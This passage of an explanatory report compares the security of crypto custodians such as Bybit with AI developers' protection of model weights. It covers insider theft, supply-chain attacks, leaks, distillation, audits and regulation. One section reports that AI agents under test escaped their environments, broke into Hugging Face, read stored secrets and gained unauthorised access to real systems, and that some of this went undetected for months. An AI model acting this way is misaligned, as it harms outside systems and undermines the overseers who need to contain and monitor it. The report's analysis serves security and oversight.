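3. On 26 December he resigned, having already booked a one-way ticket to Beijing.
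4. On 29 December Google received a tip that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. It locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads.

Google took about 19 months to discover Ding's first upload, although its logs had recorded it. The investigator who closed the case had looked into one batch of 66 files. A search of Ding's whole upload history that day would have exposed the rest before he downloaded the stolen documents to his own computer. He did so after the case was closed and, according to the Department of Justice, less than two weeks before he resigned.

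Limits on outgoing data would not have helped much either. If each page took up 300 kilobytes, 14,000 pages would come to about 4 gigabytes, or 0.2% of a 2-terabyte model. Ding could have sent that over a year without exceeding the limit of 1 gigabyte a month that RAND suggests for a researcher at SL3.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He let the trade-secret counts stand.

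On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought understated how serious the theft was. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, the State Department has since sanctioned Ding's business network, and he is appealing his conviction.

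A sentence of under a year is a modest deterrent for someone who hopes to found a company on stolen technology. But Chhabria may have judged the harm correctly, since The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding forwarded the secrets to anyone. They did allege that he sent investors a video of himself presenting Google's technology as his own.

### Shared software and signing certificates

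Developers build their programs partly from free code libraries that other people maintain, so an attacker who tampers with a popular library can reach thousands of companies at once. On 31 March 2026 attackers did this to Axios, a library with over 100 million downloads a week. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* reports that security experts attribute the attack to North Korean hackers.

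An automated process at OpenAI downloaded the tampered version of Axios and ran it. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), this process signs the company's Mac apps and had access to a signing certificate, which proves to a user's computer that an app comes from OpenAI. With a copy of the certificate, a thief could make a fake ChatGPT app look genuine. OpenAI concluded from the timing that the malware had probably not obtained the certificate, but replaced it anyway.

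OpenAI blamed its own settings, which let the process fetch whichever version of an outside component currently carried a certain label, instead of one fixed version, and accept new packages as soon as they were released. A waiting period helps because other users often discover a malicious package soon after its release. Custodians delay payments to new addresses for much the same reason.

A second attack came in May through a library called TanStack. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), malware infected two employees' computers and stole a limited number of credentials from code repositories those employees could open. The repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's iPhone, Mac and Windows apps. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had reached customer data, production systems or intellectual property, or had misused the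 credentials. It isolated the affected systems, brought in an outside forensics firm, and replaced the credentials and certificates.

OpenAI had started installing protection against such packages after the Axios attack, but the two infected computers had not yet received it. Partial coverage is weaker than it sounds when malware tries every machine. Suppose a company has 2,000 computers, 5% of them are unprotected, and each unprotected one has a 2% chance of installing a bad package. The chance of at least one infection is

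$$1-(1-0.02)^{100}\approx 87\%$$

The figures are invented, but the lesson is to protect the computers that can reach important secrets first.

The certificates were also not kept in a hardware security module (HSM), where a custodian would normally keep a signing key of that value. OpenAI could at least revoke them.

Both attacks hit many companies, and nothing suggests that the attackers singled out OpenAI. The attacks therefore show how well OpenAI coped with indiscriminate malware, but not how it would fare against a group that studied its staff for months, as Binance's attackers did.

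Suppliers can also leak data they hold for a developer. In November 2025 OpenAI told customers that an intruder at Mixpanel, a firm that analysed website traffic for it, had copied the names and email addresses of some users of its developer service. The theft did not depend on a failure in OpenAI's own software. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel.

### Anthropic's lapses in spring 2026

In late March 2026, a wrong setting in the system Anthropic used to prepare its website left unpublished files publicly accessible. They included a draft about Claude Mythos, a model the company had not yet announced. Outside researchers and journalists found the files. Anthropic then closed off access and blamed human error.

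Days later, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code, its programming assistant, with a file that let anyone reconstruct the program's source code. An outsider noticed, and copies spread quickly. Anthropic called it a packaging mistake and said the release had exposed no customer data or credentials. Claude Code runs on users' own computers and contains no model weights, but Anthropic could not get the code back after it had spread.

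Neither mistake needed an attacker. In both cases internal material reached the public without an effective check.

The third case is closer to Bybit's, because the outsiders got in through a supplier. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, a small group on a private Discord channel gained access on the day Anthropic announced the programme.

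Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, so the access came through a supplier. The group guessed the model's location with the help of information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from a second supplier, Mercor, a startup that helps companies train AI.

The group could use the model but not copy its weights. Bloomberg reported that the group had been using it continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and, more worryingly, still had access at the time of the report. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

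### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) when some of them left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the news site Axios's summary of OpenAI's August report, the agents took full control of at least one of Hugging Face's machines and also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

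Stored secrets are typically the passwords and access keys that programs use to reach other systems. The access they give matters more than how many there are, because one key to stored model weights would be worth more to an attacker than hundreds of keys to test servers.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found four days later that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

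RAND's 2024 measures against insiders, such as regular screening, are meant for people. AI agents also work inside a developer's network with their own permissions, and many can act at once. A developer that gives them broad access to save its engineers' time adds insiders that the usual staff checks do not cover. Crypto firms are starting to face this problem too, since Binance's attackers used one of its internal AI tools.

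Anthropic had a similar problem outside its own network. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces them to a wrong setting in another company's test environment that left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic had deliberately switched off the safeguards that normally stop Claude from hacking. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests.

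In a letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office wrote that, by the company's own account, the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its case. The office argued that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Casar's office is a critic, but the dates come from Anthropic and support the office's argument.

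### Weights that left with permission

Neither of the two known leaks of leading models' weights required a break-in. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, its new language model, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted them on an internet forum for anyone to download. In January 2024 a model called "miqu" appeared online, and users noticed it behaved like one of Mistral's. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older model.

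In both cases the developer had chosen to hand over the file. Two-person approval, limits on outgoing data and confidential computing on the developer's own machines protect copies it controls, so they would not have stopped a recipient from passing on a copy. To avoid such leaks, a developer has to keep the weights and let customers send requests, or run the model on the customer's hardware inside an enclave that will not release the weights.

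The leaked files were also small. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion weights, or about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Today's largest models are many times bigger, but their size would not deter a recipient who has the whole file and plenty of time.

Closed developers share their model weights with fewer recipients than Meta did, but they do still share them. Anthropic relies on partners to host its models, so employees at those partners could, in principle, leak the weights as Mistral's customer did. Even if a contract made that person liable, Anthropic could not retrieve the leaked file.

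### Copying a model through its answers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with all three.

The imitator gets a different model that has learned some of Claude's skills, possibly without Claude's refusals, and it still has to pay for training. How much it gains depends on how good its own model already was, so the number of exchanges is a poor measure of the loss.

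Limits on outgoing data are nearly useless against this. If exchanges averaged 8 kilobytes of text, 16 million of them would total 128 gigabytes, more than RAND's SL4 limit would allow out in a year for a 2-terabyte model. But each answer looks like any other, so a developer has to look for groups of accounts that ask similar questions, pay in similar ways or work at suspiciously regular hours. This resembles a bank's fraud detection more than a custodian's protection of its keys.

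Distillation breaches a developer's terms but does not involve stealing its files. Counting it together with theft would make the industry's security look worse than it is, since a developer could protect its weights perfectly and still have its model distilled. It would be equally wrong to count the lack of a break-in as a success if a rival can get most of what it wants by paying for the model's answers.

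### What the lack of a known theft shows

No AI developer appears to have publicly confirmed that an outsider stole the weights of a closed frontier model. How much comfort that gives depends on how quickly such a theft would come to light. The cases above give some idea:

| Case | Time from start to public knowledge | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal messages | More than a year | Press report |
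| Google's chip documents | About 21 months | Indictment, after a tip to Google |
| Anthropic's test incidents | About three months | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Outsiders using Mythos Preview | About two weeks | Press report |
| Axios library at OpenAI | 10 days | OpenAI's notice |

The quick cases involved attacks that other companies were already discussing, or a group of people chatting online, while the slow ones involved someone trying to stay hidden, or a company that saw no need to tell anyone. Theft of weights by a spy would resemble the slow cases. The table leaves out undiscovered incidents, so the true delays are probably longer.

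Suppose thefts were equally likely at any time in the past $T$ months, and each became public at a steady rate, after $m$ months on average. The chance $d$ that a theft would be public by now is then

$$d=1-\frac{m}{T}\left(1-e^{-T/m}\right)$$

With an average delay of 18 months, $d$ is about 57% for thefts over the past three years and about 15% for a model that has existed for only six months. Hearing of no theft would therefore reduce the odds that one occurred by more than half over the three years, but by only 15% for the newest model, which is usually the one most worth stealing. Both reductions are generous because the formula assumes that every theft eventually becomes public, which RAND's experts doubted.

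The silence is stronger evidence against theft by others. A criminal would want a ransom or a buyer, and someone who leaked weights for fun would post them online, as happened with LLaMA. A company that sold access to a stolen model would risk users recognising it from its answers, as happened with miqu. It is therefore fairly unlikely that anyone who wanted money or attention has stolen weights.

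Anthropic's claim that three companies used thousands of fake accounts to distill Claude offers a little more reassurance that Claude's weights haven't been stolen, because a company that already had them would have less reason to do this. But that reasoning applies only to those three companies, and an intelligence service that had the weights might not share them with a private firm.

### What developers have tightened

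After the Axios and TanStack attacks, OpenAI introduced a waiting period before its systems accept new packages, added software that checks where packages come from, and strengthened the protection of credentials in the systems that build its products. These measures address the route the attackers used. The TanStack attack showed that the waiting period had not reached every computer, and OpenAI has not published how many computers it now covers.

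Anthropic's post of 31 August followed the test incidents. The company had halted outside cyber tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that it then resumed testing with plans for stronger containment and monitoring, new rules for outside testers, and changes to the models themselves. It also moved 150 product engineers to mainly security work and planned an independent review with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and had already reviewed OpenAI's incident.

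The 150 engineers alone exceed the 100 or so security staff that RAND suggests for SL4. But RAND also wants at least ten people with experience of state-level hackers, and moving product engineers into security does not provide them. The engineers could still be very useful for routine work such as finding wrong settings, removing unneeded permissions and installing a new control on every computer. Most of the spring and summer incidents came from failures of that sort.

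The August measures are mainly meant to keep models inside their tests rather than to stop thieves from taking the weights, but monitoring can help with both. A system that detects an agent using a password it should not have would probably also detect a person doing so. If a developer finds intrusions sooner, its silence about stolen weights will be better evidence that nobody has taken them. Anthropic could show progress by publishing how long its staff take to detect test intrusions, ideally ones run by outsiders without warning. In April 2026 the figure for a real incident was about three months.

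## Outside rules and audits for custodians and AI developers

AI developers mostly decide for themselves what to disclose about their security. Crypto custodians in New York have less choice, because the state's Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) licenses them, examines them and can fine them. From 1 January 2027, an office in the same department will also oversee the largest AI developers, but under a much less demanding law.

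### New York's custody guidance is about bankruptcy

NYDFS supervises crypto firms that hold a BitLicense, its licence for the industry, or a charter as a limited purpose trust company. Its best-known document on custody, the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Guidance on Custodial Structures for Customer Protection in the Event of Insolvency* (2023), tells these firms how to make sure customers get their coins back if the firm fails. NYDFS replaced it on 30 September 2025. The new version covers the same ground in more detail, according to Arnold & Porter's *SEC and New York DFS Release New Cryptocurrency Guidance on Custody* (2025), a law firm's summary:

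- The custodian keeps customers' coins apart from its own. It may hold many customers' coins in one wallet if its records show who owns what.
- It holds the coins only for safekeeping and may not, for example, pledge them as collateral for a loan.
- It needs NYDFS's approval before a sub-custodian holds coins for it. The sub-custodian must have a New York licence or charter, or answer to a regulator with substantially similar rules, and must accept New York's standards in its contract.
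- It gives customers its terms in writing before their first transaction.

None of these points concerns how a custodian guards its keys. A custodian could follow them all and still have its coins stolen, and its customers would then have a clear legal claim to coins it no longer holds. The 2023 text called for approval of "any new sub-custody or third-party arrangement", which might include a supplier of wallet software. But the passage is about firms that hold coins, and Safe, which supplied Bybit's wallet software, never held Bybit's keys.

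### The cybersecurity rules

New York's security requirements are in two regulations. Part 200 of the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, the BitLicense rules, covers security in its section *Cyber security program*. Part 500 applies to every firm that the New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) licenses, including banks and insurers. NYDFS tightened Part 500 in 2023 with its *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500*.

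| | Part 200 | Part 500, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Test break-ins | Every year | Every year, from inside and outside the network |
| Search for known flaws | Every quarter | As often as the firm's risk assessment requires |
| Responsible officer | A chief information security officer | The same, reporting to the board every year |
| Logins | Access controls in a written policy | Multi-factor login for everyone, unless the officer approves an equivalent |
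| Yearly statement to NYDFS | A report on weaknesses and proposed repairs | A certificate of compliance, or an admission of what was missing |
| Notice of incidents | Not in the security section | Within 72 hours |

The chief executive and the security officer must both sign the Part 500 statement, which gives each of them a personal reason to check that it is true. The firm must keep the supporting records for five years.

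Part 500 lets firms do much of the checking themselves. Qualified employees may carry out the yearly penetration test. Only "Class A" companies, broadly those with over 2,000 staff or $1 billion in yearly revenue, must arrange independent audits, and a firm's own auditors count as independent if they are free from management's influence. NYDFS had proposed a yearly audit but let firms set the timing according to their risks, according to JD Supra, a legal publisher. State examiners are therefore the main outside check.

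The last requirements of the amendment, including the wider rule on multi-factor login, took effect on 1 November 2025, according to NCC Group, a security company. That was more than eight months after the Bybit theft, but an earlier date would not have helped, because Safe already used multi-factor login and the thieves stole tokens issued after login.

Two provisions come closer to addressing the weakness at Bybit. Part 200 requires written procedures to ensure the security of "all applications utilized by the Licensee", which would include a supplier's signing page. Part 500 requires a firm to assess the security of its outside service providers, but counts only companies with access to the firm's non-public information. Safe could have argued that it saw only wallet addresses and payments that anyone can read on the blockchain. NYDFS would probably have had the better argument, because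 the regulation also counts business information as non-public if tampering with it would seriously harm the firm. A draft payment fits that description until the network receives it.

Both provisions let the firm decide how to check its supplier. A New York custodian could have met them by sending Safe a questionnaire and adding a clause to the contract, and neither step would have revealed that a single developer could change Safe's live website.

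### What examinations have found

NYDFS imposed its first crypto penalty on a firm that had certified its compliance despite failing to meet the requirements. White & Case's *New York State Department of Financial Services Imposes $30 Million Fine* describes the case against Robinhood Crypto, the crypto arm of a share-trading app. In a routine examination covering January to September 2019, NYDFS found that the firm relied on its parent's security programme, which did not address the particular risks of crypto. The firm had not carried out the required risk assessment and lacked adequate policies on matters such as system monitoring and incident response.

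In August 2022 Robinhood Crypto agreed to pay $30 million, partly for failures in its controls against money laundering. It also had to hire an independent consultant who would report to NYDFS. The agreement came almost three years after the examined period ended.

Genesis Global Trading, which bought and sold crypto for its own account, paid $8 million in January 2024 to settle with the New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) and gave up its licence while it was winding down. Hunton, a law firm, reports that Genesis's cybersecurity risk assessment did not identify which systems needed work. According to Fortune (2024), a first examination covered May 2018 to March 2019 and found deficiencies in the cybersecurity programme, and a second ran to March 2022. ABA Banking Journal's *Crypto firm Genesis settles with NYDFS, pays $8 Million and forfeits BitLicense* (2024) reports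 that Genesis wrongly certified its compliance for 2019 and 2020, though the company neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

In both cases the firm told the regulator that its security met the rules, and examiners later found that it did not. A signed certificate is therefore weak evidence unless someone checks it. The examiners found these gaps without a theft to prompt them, which is the main advantage of supervision over waiting for an incident. But they were too slow. Genesis kept its licence for years after the first examination, and attackers who noticed the same weaknesses would have acted before the second.

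NYDFS's largest crypto settlements have been about money laundering and compliance more than security. Coinbase settled for $100 million in January 2023 over its compliance programme, and a crypto trust company settled for $48.5 million in August 2025 over weak anti-money-laundering controls (Orrick, *NYDFS announces $48.5M settlement over anti-money laundering deficiencies*, 2025). The department's recent cybersecurity-only cases involve much smaller sums, such as the $250,000 that a money transmitter paid in August 2026 after a ransomware attack (National Law Review, *NYDFS Secures $250,000 Cybersecurity Settlement with Money Transmitter*). Penalties also depend on a firm's size and conduct, so these figures are only a rough guide to the department's priorities, but a custodian planning its compliance budget would notice the difference.

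NYDFS holds firms responsible for weaknesses that begin with a supplier. In April 2026 two Delta Dental insurance companies agreed to pay $2.25 million in a case over a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer product they had bought. The law firm Pillsbury takes the case to mean that firms remain directly accountable when they rely on vendors. If Bybit had been a New York licensee, blaming Safe probably would not have been a sufficient defense.

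In September 2026 the department also issued guidance on risk assessments. Lowenstein Crypto's *Crypto Brief* lists basic faults that the department's examiners kept finding, even at firms that expect an examination. These included incomplete inventories of systems and a mismatch between the risks firms had identified and the controls they used.

### What SOC reports and certificates test

Clients of custodians also often rely on private auditors. One common type of audit is a SOC report, in which an independent accountant examines a service company's controls under standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A SOC 1 report covers controls that affect clients' financial statements, such as those for reporting balances correctly. A SOC 2 report always covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

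Each report is also either Type 1 or Type 2. In a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant tests whether the controls worked throughout a period, often six to twelve months.

Such tests usually use samples. If staff skip a control in 2% of payments and the accountant looks at 25, the chance of finding at least one lapse is $1-0.98^{25}$, or about 40%. If staff never did a check, the sample would reveal it, but only if the company had listed that check as one of its controls. The AICPA sets broad criteria, and the company writes its own controls to meet them. A custodian whose written procedure is "three authorised people approve each transfer" could therefore pass by showing three signatures, which Bybit's fraudulent transfer also had.

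The company may also leave a supplier's controls out of the report and describe only how it monitors the supplier. A careful client would check which suppliers' controls are missing before reading the auditor's opinion.

US regulators give these documents legal weight. Since September 2025, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission have allowed investment advisers and funds to keep crypto with state trust companies that meet certain conditions. According to Arnold & Porter, the adviser or fund must review the trust company's recent audited accounts and "satisfactory internal control reports" to satisfy itself that the company has proper policies on matters such as managing private keys. The auditor's choice of what to test therefore matters more, because fund managers are unlikely to inspect the vaults themselves.

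ISO 27001, the standard Bybit was certified under, is broader and less detailed about any one control. A company assesses its risks, chooses controls from the standard's list and explains any it leaves out. Auditors from a certification body check the company's security management system, then normally return every year during the certificate's three-year term. A company can limit the certificate to certain offices or services, so being certified doesn't mean the whole company was audited.

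The CryptoCurrency Security Standard (CCSS) is the standard most specific to keys. An industry body, the CryptoCurrency Certification Consortium, maintains it. It covers how a firm creates, stores, uses and retires keys, how it responds if one leaks, and how it grants and revokes keyholders' access. The standard has three levels, and a weak result in one area lowers the overall grade. This is stricter than averaging the results and fits how thefts happen, since a thief may need only one weakness.

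Under CCSS, staff should also verify the destination and amount of a payment before using a key. This is the closest requirement in any of these standards to the step that failed at Bybit. Whether a CCSS auditor would have caught the weakness depends on how they interpreted the requirement. Bybit's signers could have phoned each other and correctly confirmed that the exchange wanted to move ether to its warm wallet, but the data on the signing device didn't match that request. To find the weakness, an auditor would have had to ask how signers knew that the two matched.

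AI developers have some of these documents too. OpenAI and Anthropic tell business customers that they hold SOC 2 Type 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. Those customers mainly want to know that their own data are safe, and companies set the scope of the reports accordingly. The reports are good evidence that a developer manages ordinary security in an orderly way, but they reveal little about whether a spy could copy the model weights unless they cover the training and research systems where many copies are kept.

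### What proof of reserves leaves out

Exchanges also publish proofs of reserves, which became common after the exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 without the coins it owed its customers. In the usual method, the exchange shows which addresses it controls, often by signing a message with their keys, and anyone can add up the coins there. To show what it owes, it builds a Merkle tree by hashing each customer's balance, then hashing the results in pairs until one hash is left, which it publishes.

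To check that the total includes their balance, a customer needs only the neighbouring hash at each step up the tree. With 60 million customers, that is 26 hashes, because 2^26 is about 67 million. If the exchange has changed or omitted the balance, the customer's calculation won't produce the published hash.

An exchange that leaves customer accounts out of its proof of reserves is caught only if an affected customer checks. If one customer in a thousand checks, leaving out a thousand accounts has about a 63% chance of being noticed, while leaving out fifty very large ones has only a 5% chance. An outside auditor with access to the exchange's records can reduce this problem. The proof also covers only a single moment, so an exchange could borrow coins for the day, and it may not show loans for which the exchange has pledged the same coins.

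New York's approach is stricter here because custodians must be ready to reconcile their books with the blockchain whenever NYDFS asks, including during a visit.

Even a good proof of reserves covers only solvency. An accurate report on Bybit the day before the theft would have shown the ether in the cold wallet, but not that one approved message could replace the program controlling that wallet. Signing a message to prove control of an address shows that the keys work without showing how well they are protected. Proofs of reserves were more useful after the theft, when customers wanted to know whether Bybit had replaced what it lost.

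### Who was checking Bybit

In February 2025, no supervisor comparable to NYDFS was responsible for Bybit as a whole. The exchange had no BitLicense and did not accept American customers. It was based in Dubai, where the crypto regulator had given it provisional approval in September 2024 but did not yet allow it to operate. It could legally operate in some other countries, including Kazakhstan. India's anti-money-laundering authority had fined it in January 2025 for doing business there without registering. Austria licensed it under the EU's crypto regulation in May 2025, three months after the theft.

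None of these authorities is known to have examined how Bybit's signers approved transfers from the cold wallet. Bybit itself advertised two outside checks, its ISO 27001 certificate and its proofs of reserves. The table shows what each kind of check normally covers, including those that did not apply to Bybit.

| Check | What it would have examined at the signing page |
|---|---|
| ISO 27001 | Whether Bybit had a process for managing supplier risks |
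| Proof of reserves | Nothing |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Whether signers followed Bybit's written procedure |
| CCSS | Whether staff verified destination and amount before signing |
| Yearly test break-in under New York rules | Bybit's own systems, probably not Safe's website |
| New York rules on suppliers and applications | Whether Bybit had assessed Safe and written procedures for its use |
| Audit of Safe's contracts | The code on the blockchain, not the page customers loaded |

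Probably none of these would have found the altered file, which was live for less than two days. More realistically, one of them might have shown months earlier that Bybit had no independent way to confirm what its devices were signing. An alert CCSS auditor or New York examiner might have asked whether it had one. Bybit had already noticed that its approvers could not see full transaction details, so an honest answer would have exposed the problem. But the question wasn't on the checklist, so auditors were not required to ask it. The Radiant Capital theft, which should have led to its addition, had happened only four months before the Bybit theft.

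A test break-in would have been more direct. An authorized tester could have set up a copy of the signing page that showed one transaction and sent another to the devices, then counted how many signers objected. Such a test costs little and does not require access to Safe's systems. A firm could easily add it to the yearly test that New York already requires, if it counts its signers as part of the system.

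### The European rules for AI developers

AI developers face newer rules than custodians do, and the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring security for model weights. Under Article 55, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (broadly, the most capable models) must ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure, but the Act does not define "adequate". Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025.

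Developers that sign the code's safety and security chapter commit to stating a security goal that specifies which attackers their defences are meant to stop. These include at least insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. That range is similar to the one in RAND's SL3, though the code does not use RAND's scale. The code recommends measures such as keeping a register of every device and place where the model weights are stored, and encrypting the weights wherever they are stored or sent. Developers may use other measures that achieve the same aims.

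OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the EU's whole code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the EU AI Act, but has to show the regulator by other means that it complies.

The code also gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including theft of its weights. They report to the European Commission's AI Office, so the public may never hear of the breach. Even a confidential report would be a large improvement on OpenAI's handling of its 2023 break-in, which it did not report to any authority. The duty to report begins only when the developer knows of the breach, which a spy would try to hide.

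Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents and carry out its own evaluations of a model. In 2026 it asked developers about their security practices, a step toward using these powers. The answers to such requests are still companies' descriptions of themselves, although a company that misleads the Commission in reply to a formal request risks a fine. The code recommends outside security reviews, which leaves developers more discretion than a yearly inspection would.

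### The American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from theft or tampering. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer can comply with a weak framework. But developers must follow what they publish, and the state can fine them for false statements, so the law gives some legal force to the voluntary frameworks they already had.

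California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Theft of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the best American model and used them quietly, the developer would not have to report it under this rule. This is a strange gap, because by the time someone is hurt, it is much too late to do anything about the copy.

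New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration portal on 10 November. A new office within NYDFS, called DIGIT, will run the system. The main duties for large developers are:

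- They publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, it must cover the security of model weights and evaluation by third parties.
- They report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- Every three months they send DIGIT a summary of the catastrophic risks they have found in their own use of their models. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) gives the threshold as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage.

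The 72-hour deadline matches Part 500's, but the two laws apply to different events. New York settled the final text of the RAISE Act in March 2026 after negotiations that brought it close to California's law, so it probably also leaves out thefts that hurt nobody. Copying Part 500's definition into AI law would not fix this, because it covers incidents likely to harm a material part of a firm's normal operations. A theft of coins does that, but a thief who copies weights leaves the developer's service running as before. A law written for weights would have to make the unauthorised copying itself reportable.

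The penalties are also lower than those custodians have paid. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, while Robinhood Crypto paid $30 million. The RAISE Act's large developers all earn at least $500 million a year. State officials might find several violations in one case, and *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November. Even so, developers probably fear bad publicity more than the fines.

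The RAISE Act may lead to outside tests. New York has set up a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, that will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. It is not yet clear whether the centre will also test security by trying to steal model weights. The published duties do not include anything like the routine on-site examinations that found the gaps at Robinhood and Genesis. Other parts of DIGIT's department have years of experience with such examinations, so New York could add them more easily than most states.

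Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, resembles the other two laws but adds independent audits of compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The audits begin in 2028. The word "compliance" suggests that auditors will compare a developer's practice with its own framework. If so, they will catch broken commitments but will not assess whether the commitments were strong enough. The audits would still be new, because no US law has yet required a frontier developer to let an outsider check whether its published safeguards exist.

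### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on the safety of very capable AI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The signatories include the frontier developers Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

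The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. On paper, though, its promise of an outside auditor is stronger than anything in the Californian law, and it covers Meta, which did not sign the EU code. The companies choose and pay their auditors, as custodians do for SOC reports. A custodian's clients can read the report and move their assets elsewhere, but most of the people stolen weights could harm are not the developer's customers.

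| Rule | Sets a security standard for weights? | Requires disclosure? | Requires an outside test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code | A general one; signatories must plan for criminals and insiders | Mainly to the AI Office | Recommended; the Commission can evaluate models itself |
| California SB 53 | No | Yes, a public framework | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | No | Yes, a public framework and reports to the state | No, though a state centre will evaluate systems |
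| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | No | Yes, similar to California's | Yes, compliance audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | No | Not to the public, as far as is known | Promised, but not enforceable |

Illinois's auditors will need a standard to test AI developers against. Auditors of custodians can use CCSS, which was written for cryptographic keys, and laboratories can test signing devices against a federal standard. The most detailed list for model weights is RAND's, but RAND does not offer it as a standard. An auditor could still start without one by asking a developer for its list of everywhere it stores one model's weights, then searching its systems for copies not on the list.

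## Was Bybit better or worse protected than AI developers are now?

People who worry about AI developers can build an argument on the Bybit theft:

1. Bybit kept its signing keys offline in hardware devices and needed three people to approve a transfer.
2. A state-backed group robbed it anyway, by breaking into a supplier.
3. AI developers are no better protected against such a group than Bybit was.
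4. So a state-backed group could take their model weights too.

The argument also assumes that an attack that can empty a wallet could extract a terabyte-sized file, which is far from obvious.

### How good Bybit's safeguards were

Bybit had the safeguards the argument lists, but one objection is that it used them badly, so its loss is weak evidence about careful firms. Cryptopolitan reports that Bybit used the free version of Safe's software, which critics considered more suitable for "crypto hobbyists", although more sophisticated software was available. According to heise online, experts say systems designed for large transactions had long existed, but Bybit stayed with Safe for years.

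S&P Global (2025) points out that Bybit pooled its customers' assets, which explains why one wallet held so much. Pooling is convenient for an exchange, but it let a single false approval cost $1.5 billion. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who signed last, admitted he had not fully verified the transaction on his Ledger device, according to Blockworks' *Profiting from disaster*.

Some of this criticism comes from people with something to sell. Blockworks describes a wave of companies claiming their product would have stopped the theft. But Zhou's admission was against his own interest, and Bybit had noticed months earlier that Safe's software did not work properly with its other security services.

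The argument can hold despite the objection, because it requires only that Bybit's safeguards were as good as those of AI developers are now, not that they were exemplary. An employee who approves a colleague's request for access to model weights without reading it makes the same mistake Zhou made, and outsiders can't tell how often that happens.

### How capable the thieves had to be

The FBI blames a North Korean group for the theft, and three security firms traced the break-in to Safe. The theft may not have needed a state's resources. The thieves used a fake investment program, stolen login tokens and an edited web page, and no account of the theft mentions a previously unknown software flaw. Trail of Bits sees the theft, along with those at WazirX and Radiant Capital, as part of a pattern of attackers targeting people and procedures instead of flaws in code.

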